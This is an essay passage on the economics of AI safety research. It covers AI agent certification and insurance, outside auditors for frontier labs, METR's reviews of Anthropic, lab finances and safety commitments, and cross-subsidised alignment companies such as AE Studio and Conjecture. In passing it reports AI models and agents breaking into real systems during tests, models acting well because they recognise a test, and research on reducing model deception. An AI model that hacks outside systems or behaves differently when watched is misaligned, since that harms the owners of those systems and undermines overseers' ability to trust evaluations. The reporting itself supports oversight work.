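Both deals could get known tests into wider use, but the Promptfoo deal reduces independence. A business choosing between OpenAI's agents and a competitor's would be unwise to rely only on a tester that OpenAI owns. Free tests also make it harder for independent testers to earn money to fund their research. It is too early to tell whether the two teams will keep doing original research under their new owners.

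### The AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC takes part in almost every step of the chain. Its founders are Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It has raised about €47 million, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 requirements on matters such as security, reliability and privacy. AIUC runs the technical tests, repeats them every quarter and issues the certificate. An outside auditor collects the other evidence, and the accounting firm Schellman (2026) was the first to do this.

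*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out several weaknesses. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a company has a lot of freedom over what it submits for testing. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. The closest precedent is the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

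AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes a loss. This holds to the extent that AIUC bears the losses itself, but AIUC credits "leading insurers" with offering the ElevenLabs policy. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC has less to lose from an easy test.

### What an insurance premium leaves out

An insurer sets its premium roughly like this:

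premium = probability of a loss × insured loss + expenses

Suppose a company's customer-service agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500,000 claim. Its insurer would pay $10,000 a year on average. If the insurer's expenses are $4,000, the premium is $14,000. If tests reveal a weakness and fixing it halves the chance of a claim, the premium falls to $9,000. The company would therefore spend up to $5,000 a year on the tests and the repair even if it cared only about its insurance bill.

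Insurers also limit how much they will pay, so the insured loss is either the actual loss or the limit, whichever is smaller. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports AIUC's estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. Suppose the same agent also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing such a catastrophe, and the policy has a limit of $10 million:

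| Part of the premium | Without a limit | With a $10 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Catastrophe | $10,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Expenses | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $10,014,000 | $15,000 |

Halving the chance of a catastrophe would prevent $5 million of expected harm a year but lower the premium on the limited policy by only $500. The policy therefore gives the company almost no reason to pay for research on catastrophes. Removing the limit wouldn't help, because an insurer that promised to pay $100 billion would go bankrupt before paying it all. AIUC doesn't appear to have published the limit or premium of any actual policy.

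Insurers do have a reason to study failures that affect many clients at once. If 1,000 companies bought the policy for ordinary claims, about 20 would make a claim in a normal year, costing the insurer $10 million in total. But if all their agents ran on the same model, one flaw could lead to 1,000 claims and cost $500 million. A loss that large could bankrupt the insurer, so it should pay to find out how likely one is. The answer would interest safety researchers too.

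Most insurers may not have started pricing AI risk. In a report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, AIUC estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in conventional policies that don't price it separately. Some people in the industry think warnings about this exposure are overblown and part of a campaign to sell AI insurance.

### Outside auditors by December 31

The US government has also begun to ask for assurance. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company will also form an internal team by December 31 and announce how it will monitor its models' alignment. Minimum standards for these internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and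 a committee of each company's board aims to review compliance by then.

The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. The standards are also internal to the companies, at least for now. The commitments carry out the accord the companies signed in September. Under that accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company with weak controls could pass such an audit if the controls worked as designed.

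The published terms don't specify who will pay the auditors, but presumably the companies that hire them will. Auditors report to the board committee, and the companies haven't promised to publish the findings.

President Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Trump's officials have distrusted the groups best suited to audit AI companies, because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". If companies avoid these groups to please the administration, they may choose compliance experts who know little about misaligned models.

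Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the accord's wording on models that hack systems to the recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The failures in Irregular's tests may therefore have helped increase demand for companies like Irregular.

### A trial of auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence on what happens when companies pay their own auditors. Since 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private firm to audit them every year. The system had safeguards on paper. For example, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for an inaccurate report.

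*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. Proper measurements would usually have cost more, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

With the state regulator's help, the researchers ran a two-year trial on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system:

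1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously often just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted amount:

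| System | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Repeat readings just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better incentives changed their behavior.

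The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how much readings vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants put less into the water. These plants had the most to fear from an honest audit, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties mainly for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300.

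The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, auditors could have accepted the higher pay and continued inventing readings.

The AI industry could copy the central fund fairly easily. Six companies could pay into it, and the fund could choose and pay their auditors. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. In Gujarat, a second team could take the same reading at the same place about ten days later. No instrument measures how misaligned a model is, and two honest evaluators may disagree. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Similarly, the factories knew when the auditors were coming and could run their pollution controls that day.

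Random assignment would also be difficult because few teams can evaluate the most capable AI models, whereas Gujarat had dozens of audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in industries where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and these would probably suit AI better. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Nobody has a comparable power under the White House accord, so an honest but unfavourable audit might not lead to any change.

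### METR's donors and Anthropic's redactions

METR avoids the conflict over payment by not charging the companies it assesses. It relies on donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. It used to be open to donations from lab employees other than senior decision-makers, if these made up less than half of its funding, according to METR's Elizabeth Barnes. METR still uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies, so it isn't completely independent of them.

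Anthropic gave METR a difficult case in August 2026, when it published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR published its review of that part of the report in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz sums up that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed the conclusion. An auditor who depended on Anthropic's fees might have been tempted to stress only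 the conclusion.

METR's donors can't give it access to Anthropic's records, though. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, partly because of examples that the public version left out, so readers can't fully check METR's judgment.

The same problem arose in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that "we redacted a lot" because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason is a serious one, but a company could also use it as an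 excuse to hide embarrassing facts.

METR tries to show readers how much has been withheld from its published reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed four developers, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. METR (2026) also published the original and updated versions of an earlier review of Anthropic and explained the differences.

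In October, Anthropic granted METR's researchers the same access its own employees have. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs welcomed this but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He predicts in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the researchers will spend most of their time trying to keep up with the company's documents.

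### New research or a checklist?

A tester will pay for new research if it would lose business by using old methods. Certificates often don't create that pressure, because a company that needs one only to close a sale will be satisfied with last year's tests. AIUC can still add new test scenarios as agents fail in new ways, since it bases its scenarios on documented failures.

The pressure is greater when models outgrow the tests. According to rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that its models now score too well for the tests to reveal much. Irregular and Gray Swan can charge for designing harder tests, as long as developers still want the evidence.

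A central fund could create more demand for research by offering auditors a bonus for accuracy, as Gujarat did. The fund could pay one team to plant faults in a model, as Apollo does with failures in coding sessions, and then pay auditors for each fault they found. If the team planted 20 faults and the fund paid $50,000 for each one found, an auditor whose new method found 15 instead of 12 would earn an extra $150,000. Using the method once a year at all six companies would bring in an extra $900,000 a year, enough to support a small research team. Auditors would still have no financial reason to look for kinds of faults that nobody knew how to plant.

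## Frontier developers that fund safety research from model sales

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell access to capable models and spend some of the revenue on safety research. Their researchers get a lot of computing power and direct access to the models. Anthropic's staff, unlike its customers, can read Claude's internal activity, retrain the model and compare versions from different stages of training. OpenAI needed this kind of access for its experiment with conversations about good behaviour.

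Frontier developers get their revenue from different sources. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses that use Claude for programming and office work. OpenAI also has a very large consumer business. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising, so Alphabet could fund DeepMind's safety research even if Gemini models sold badly.

### What the companies disclose

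Anthropic's finances became much clearer on October 26, 2026, when it filed publicly to sell shares on the stock market. These figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026):

| Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | about −$8 billion |
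| April to June 2026 | $11.56 billion | +$974 million |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | −$567 million |

Anthropic's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's at nearly $50 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but has postponed it until next year, so investors have no comparable public document. Alphabet is a public company, but its accounts don't report Google DeepMind's revenue or costs separately.

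None of the three companies seems to have published how much it spends on safety research, how many people do it, or what share of its computing power the research uses. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Computing accounted for $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating costs in 2025, but that includes training new models and serving customers as well as any safety research.

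A company that published its total spending on safety research would also need to define what counts. Anthropic's probes, for example, both protect its product and help its researchers study misalignment. A company could also inflate its total by counting all of its work on human feedback as safety research.

Even one per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $332 million, more than three times Hobbhahn's upper estimate of what a safety group could usefully spend on computing.

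But using computing power for research can cost a developer more in lost sales than it paid for the computing, and the loss grows with customer demand. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. If the company has more demand than it can serve, moving $100 million of computing from customers to safety research could therefore cost it roughly $170 million in sales.

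Customers haven't covered all of Anthropic's spending so far, either. According to the filing quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used about $9.4 billion of investors' money, which is little for a company of its size. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the third-quarter operating loss came after $5 billion of spending on short-term computing. Whether Anthropic makes a profit in a given quarter depends heavily on how much computing it buys.

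### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had helped develop training on human feedback. They wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and use many copies of it to work out how to align much more capable systems.

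In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Many people took this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, but the team's share would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023 and went on to use 1,000 over the four years, the team would get 20 units, or 2% of the total.

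The team apparently didn't get even its smaller share. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. A few days later, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the 20%. OpenAI doesn't seem to have released figures showing how much computing power the team received.

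OpenAI's sales were growing quickly during these months, so the company had more money for research than when it made the promise. It also had more users to serve and stronger reasons to train the next model, and serving users and training the model both required the same chips.

The promise was also hard to enforce. OpenAI never said how many chips 20% was, how much the team would receive each year or who would check. To make a similar promise credible, a company could state how much computing power the team would get each quarter and let an auditor compare that with the records of who used the chips. If the amount grew in proportion to the company's total computing power, the team's share would not shrink.

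OpenAI continued alignment research after the team was gone, including its study of broadly beneficial behaviour and its work with Apollo on scheming. But it abandoned a commitment that would have protected this work when managers wanted the computing power for something else.

### Anthropic's theory of influence

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 over concerns about safety, and they have always justified building powerful models partly by its effect on other companies. If Anthropic adopts a safety practice and still makes money, its rivals can't easily claim the practice is unaffordable, and customers, employees and regulators may press them to adopt it too. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

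The theory depends on Anthropic's success, because few companies copy a failing competitor. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the goal as making the industry better "regardless of whether Anthropic is winning or losing" (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The goal is admirable, but the company would have much less influence if it were losing.

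Critics think Anthropic's success speeds up the race towards more powerful AI. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. A Los Angeles Times column, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), points out that the filing mentions the company's purpose 42 times but warns that Anthropic may not achieve it.

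The business plan gives these critics some support. According to Mowshowitz, the plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning that AI systems increasingly build their successors, and Anthropic warns in the filing that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Claude already writes more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code. CBS News reports that Anthropic also acknowledges in the filing that flaws could pass from one model to the next, and that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate them properly.

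Anthropic's defenders reply that OpenAI and Google would be building powerful models anyway, which is true, but they might be building them more slowly without Anthropic. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, and a year later Anthropic was ahead. A competitor that can overtake the market leader in a year gives other developers a strong reason to hurry. The argument depends on whether Anthropic's influence on safety practices outweighs the harm from any added speed, which is hard to estimate because nobody has measured how much of the industry's speed comes from Anthropic.

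### Practices that spread

The best example of this influence is the safety framework, a document that sets out how a developer will test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

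Anthropic's policy gave other companies a working example to adapt, but it wasn't the only cause. METR had been promoting the idea, governments asked companies for commitments at their AI safety summits, and a few jurisdictions have begun to require some of these practices.

More recently, Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access as its employees. A month later, in November 2026, OpenAI agreed to bring in outside evaluators from Apollo and other groups. This order fits Anthropic's theory, though OpenAI had its own reasons to want help after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

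Writing a framework or admitting six researchers costs a company far less than delaying a model. Rivals are probably more willing to copy safety practices that don't slow them down.

### Commitments that weakened

Under its original policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it removed this promise and began to separate what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it made little sense to commit alone while competitors pressed ahead.

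OpenAI had made a related change to its framework in April 2025, allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Each of these changes is reasonable for a company that expects its rivals to continue regardless. Together they are more worrying, because if several developers set their standards partly by what the others do, one careless company can lower the standards of all of them.

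Anthropic updated its policy again in August, and the policy still describes safeguards for risks such as sabotage and loss of human control. In a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued that slowing down to gain even a year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk also supported a slowdown. But Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's IPO filing that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* notes that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 the same month.

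On listing day Amodei made what sounds like a stronger promise, that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are compatible if Anthropic will delay a model it believes is unsafe but won't otherwise slow down alone. Whether it delays a model would then depend largely on how it treats uncertainty about risk. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and if they can't, Anthropic won't know when a delay is needed.

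### What a delay costs

Anthropic delayed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic's IPO filing warns that such delays could postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead.

If a new model would raise sales by 10%, each month of delay would cost about $675 million in revenue at October's rate. Anthropic was willing to risk a loss like this for security, but the security work also protected its business, since a thief with a copy of the model could offer the same product without paying to develop it. The delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a similar loss for a precaution that protected only other people.

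OpenAI has also accepted delays. It paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and in late September it held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests. Both decisions came soon after a very public failure, when releasing another dangerous model would have been especially damaging.

Anthropic's spending commitments will make it harder to delay new models for long. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, more than its current annual sales. Anthropic must make many of these payments whether or not it uses the computing power. If it stopped releasing better models for a year and customers left, most of its costs would remain.

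The stock-market listing gives Anthropic some protection. The company expected to receive about $79.4 billion from the sale, which, with the cash and investments it held in June, would cover roughly two years of those payments without any revenue. Outside shareholders also can't easily force a change of course, because the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic can therefore afford a pause of a few months if the founders want one, but a pause of several years would probably require its suppliers to renegotiate.

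### Does safety sell?

Amodei has said that "businesses value trust and reliability", and Fortune credits Anthropic's emphasis on trust and caution with helping it win large customers. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026. But these customers were also buying one of the best programming tools available, so their purchases don't show how much they cared about safety.

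A good test would offer business buyers a choice between models with the same quality and price but different safety records, then raise the price of the safer one until they switched. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for frontier models. It would also need to separate several things that people call safety, because different people suffer when each is missing:

| What the supplier offers | Who mainly suffers without it | Should the customer pay for it? |
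|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes | The customer and its clients | Yes |
| Privacy for the customer's data | The customer and its clients | Yes |
| Protection against hackers | The customer, and sometimes many others | Yes, for its own losses |
| A lower chance of catastrophe | Almost everyone | Very little |

Business surveys mostly cover the first three. In McKinsey's 2025 survey of AI use, for example, nearly a third of respondents said their organisations had suffered from inaccurate output. This is good evidence of a market for reliability, but it doesn't show whether the same managers would pay more to a supplier that was less likely to lose control of its models.

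Customers probably wouldn't pay much for precautions against a catastrophe. Suppose a precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which prevents $100 million of expected harm a year. A customer that would bear a millionth of the damage gains $100 a year from it. If all 11,900 of Anthropic's larger customers gained that much and paid the full amount, Anthropic would collect about $1.2 million a year. Each customer could also refuse to pay and hope that the others paid.

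Sales after safety incidents are more direct evidence, though still poor. The public learned in the summer of 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic's revenue still rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, but it had risen about 145% the quarter before, so one could argue that the incidents scared some customers away.

Mowshowitz has other explanations. OpenAI's competing model was impressive, users disliked several of Anthropic's releases, and Anthropic's Fable model had problems with data retention (how long a supplier keeps what customers send it). Some people also blamed the time of year. He expected growth to recover because of Opus 5.5, and the October figure suggests it did. If he is right, buyers reacted to quality and privacy, and the break-ins made little difference. Customers might have reacted differently if Claude had broken into their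 own systems.

In its filing, Anthropic warns that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong, so this is weak evidence about what managers expect. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that customers reliably pay extra for those measures.

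### What the Pentagon dispute cost

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. It stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which also threatened its sales to businesses that work with the government. OpenAI quickly announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

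Anthropic's finance chief warned in court papers in March that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year. Its total revenue nevertheless grew extremely fast:

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Stage of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about $9 billion | Before the public conflict |
| February 2026 | about $14 billion | The Pentagon's ultimatum |
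| Early March | more than $19 billion | Just after the designation |
| April | more than $30 billion | Dispute continuing |
| End of October | about $81 billion | Anthropic still barred as a Pentagon supplier |

The February and March figures come from Small's *Anthropic More Than Doubled Its Revenue to Nearly $20 Billion* (2026). The April figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026), which also reports that the number of customers spending over $1 million a year doubled to 1,000 in less than two months. In late October, CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* still described Anthropic as barred from supplying the Pentagon.

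The lost $200 million contract was worth about five days of sales at February's rate and less than one day at October's. The indirect cost is harder to estimate because nobody knows how many government contractors would otherwise have bought Claude. If Anthropic was already short of computing power, it could have sold the capacity they didn't use to other customers.

The refusal also brought in some customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and the research firm Sensor Tower found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in one day after OpenAI announced its agreement. This is some of the clearest evidence that a developer's principles can affect what people use. But deleting a free app takes little effort, and most of Anthropic's growth came from businesses. Small attributes the growth in early 2026 to strong demand for Anthropic's products, especially its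 coding agent, Claude Code.

The dispute was also about how a government may use AI. Someone who switched to Claude because they oppose mass surveillance may have no opinion about misaligned models. The Pentagon could turn to another supplier, so Anthropic's refusal limited its own role more than the government's use of AI.

Anthropic expects its positions on safety and regulation to keep drawing political backlash and warns investors of this in the filing, CNA reports. The company could afford its conflict with the Pentagon because the Pentagon was a minor customer. But two other customers provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and neither had a long-term contract. If both had made the same demand as the Pentagon, refusing could have cost Anthropic about $1.1 billion a year when it was already losing $8 billion.

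## Paying for research that no customer buys

A company can pay for alignment research that its customers don't want if it makes a profit on something else and its owners are willing to spend it. Economists call this a cross-subsidy. It gives researchers more freedom than any other business model, because they don't have to produce anything a customer would recognise as useful, but it also gives the company the least reason to keep them.

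### AE Studio's consulting business

AE Studio, which argued for a negative alignment tax, is a consultancy in Los Angeles with about 150 staff and no outside investors. Its work for clients such as the airline Azul and Pimsleur, which makes language courses, does not depend on alignment research. AE Studio credits its pricing, network and marketing systems with $6 million a week in new revenue for Azul.

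AE Studio first did its own research on brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain to a machine. It hoped they would make people intelligent enough to help solve the alignment problem. The company says it decided in 2022 that AI was advancing too quickly for this to work, and switched its research to alignment. A company that sold interpretability software couldn't have changed direction so easily, because its customers would have objected.

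Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that the equivalent of 15 people work full-time on AE's alignment research. AE doesn't seem to publish its accounts, but an invented example shows how sensitive such a team can be to a fall in revenue. Suppose each researcher costs $300,000 a year and the consultancy makes a profit of $4.5 million on revenue of $30 million, just enough to pay all 15. If revenue fell by 10% and the consultancy's other costs stayed the same, its profit would fall to $1.5 million, enough to pay only five researchers.

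Grants can make up for bad years, and AE now relies on them. Its older website described the research as "self-funded and independent", while AE Studio's current site describes the team as "Independent and grant-funded". AE has also founded a nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation, whose funders include the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. In August, AE Studio (2026) still said that it reinvests its commercial success in alignment research, so the consultancy probably pays for part of the work and donors for the rest. Outsiders can't tell how much research the cross-subsidy supports without knowing the proportions.

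### What the money has paid for

AE looks for ideas that other researchers have neglected, and accepts that each one will probably fail. If each idea had a 2% chance of working and the chances were independent, ten ideas would give an 18% chance of at least one success, and fifty would give 64%. But the chances may not be independent. If most of the ideas would fail on systems more intelligent than people, trying more of them won't help much. Few customers would pay for research with a 2% chance of working, so somebody else has to fund it.

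One of AE's ideas is self-other overlap, which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. AE reasons that to deceive someone, a model has to treat its own perspective differently from that person's. AE reports that the training reduced deceptive responses by up to 97% in the models it tested.

Another project tries to make dangerous knowledge removable. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a method called GRAM, which AE developed with Anthropic. It works like this:

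1. Before training, the researchers add a small group of extra neurons to each layer of a language model for every dangerous subject, such as virology.
2. When the model trains on virology text, the virology neurons learn from it every time. The model's general parameters learn from it less often, and sometimes not at all.
3. After training, the developer can delete the virology neurons, and most of the knowledge goes with them.

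The researchers tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four sensitive subjects. The training text included 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million on each subject. One training run produced five versions of the model that performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered text. The four removable modules allow 16 combinations, so a developer could give a vetted biology laboratory the virology module and withhold it from everyone else.

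The versions without a module also resisted attempts to train the knowledge back in. But the largest model in the study had only 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in its production models. GRAM is AI safety research because it protects against misuse, but it wouldn't make a misaligned model pursue better goals.

No customer seems to have commissioned GRAM, but one may still buy it. The US Defense Department's AI office lists it as "Awardable", which lets agencies consider it for a contract but doesn't mean any has signed one. Cross-subsidy could therefore fund an idea until it is developed enough to sell. This would be more useful than a permanent subsidy, because the consultancy could start on another idea once the first one sold.

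AE Studio's *About AE* makes the stronger claim that client work and alignment research improve each other because people move between them. Engineers who have built systems for an airline probably do run experiments faster, but it is harder to see how working on airline pricing would help them understand deception in AI systems.

### The case for more alignment startups

AE wants many more people to found alignment companies, even if they have no complete plan for solving alignment, because a founder can start with a small part of the problem. A team whose first idea fails has still learned to work together, and employees of a successful company may become investors or donors. AE also recommends consulting as training for future founders and hopes other consultancies will copy its model.

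AE acknowledges that such companies might speed up AI development or slowly turn into ordinary AI companies. It answers the first worry much as Hobbhahn does for monitors, arguing that too many people already work on capabilities for a few startups to matter. This doesn't address the second worry, because when a company abandons alignment, the field loses that company's researchers even if the company adds little to capabilities.

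The argument also relies on an assumption from venture capital, that most startups will fail and a few successes will make up for them. Investors can measure this in money, because one company that returns a hundred times the investment covers the losses from dozens of failures. But a company doing alignment research could succeed financially without its research helping anyone, and investors would still count it as a success.

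### Conjecture

Conjecture, a company founded in London by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, planned to subsidise its research with revenue from products it had not yet invented. Most of the early team came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models. In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) named investors including Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Sam Bankman-Fried, and said that the founders kept complete control.

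Leahy explained the plan in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (2022), a public question session that Adam Shimi of Conjecture hosted. The company would train its own language models for research, and separate teams would build software on top of them. Leahy expected products to be "easy" because AI was creating so many opportunities. He wanted to be able, in five years, to use a billion dollars to set up many small teams working on different alignment ideas.

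Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, asked why Conjecture needed products when donors such as FTX had so much money. Leahy replied that donors attached more conditions than venture investors did and were less willing to give an unproven team the tens of millions of dollars Conjecture wanted. When FTX collapsed seven months later, Conjecture was also exposed, because Bankman-Fried, who ran FTX, was one of its investors.

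Conjecture published a lot of research for a young company, even though its policy was to keep results private unless it decided they were safe to release. Its work included an influential account of language models as simulators of many characters. Its research on sparse autoencoders led to something a customer wanted, but the seller was Goodfire, which later used this kind of network in Rakuten's filter.

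Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, transcribed speech. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 assessment, estimated that about a third of Conjecture's staff worked on products and described Verbalize as not yet a commercial success. By then, Conjecture had moved its research from interpretability to "cognitive emulation", which meant building AI systems that solve problems in small, humanlike steps that people can inspect, much as Elicit does with scientific papers. In early 2024, Conjecture said it was "all in" on this approach.

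Conjecture then tried to sell a programming tool called Tactics, which it described as "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". The product and the research were now almost the same project, which was the opposite of the original plan. Commercial pressure may have shifted the research, or the founders may have found a research idea that was also easier to sell.

In March 2026, Leahy announced that he was leaving Conjecture and joined ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, according to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*. He had apparently decided that political action was a better use of his time than an alignment company.

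### Aligned AI

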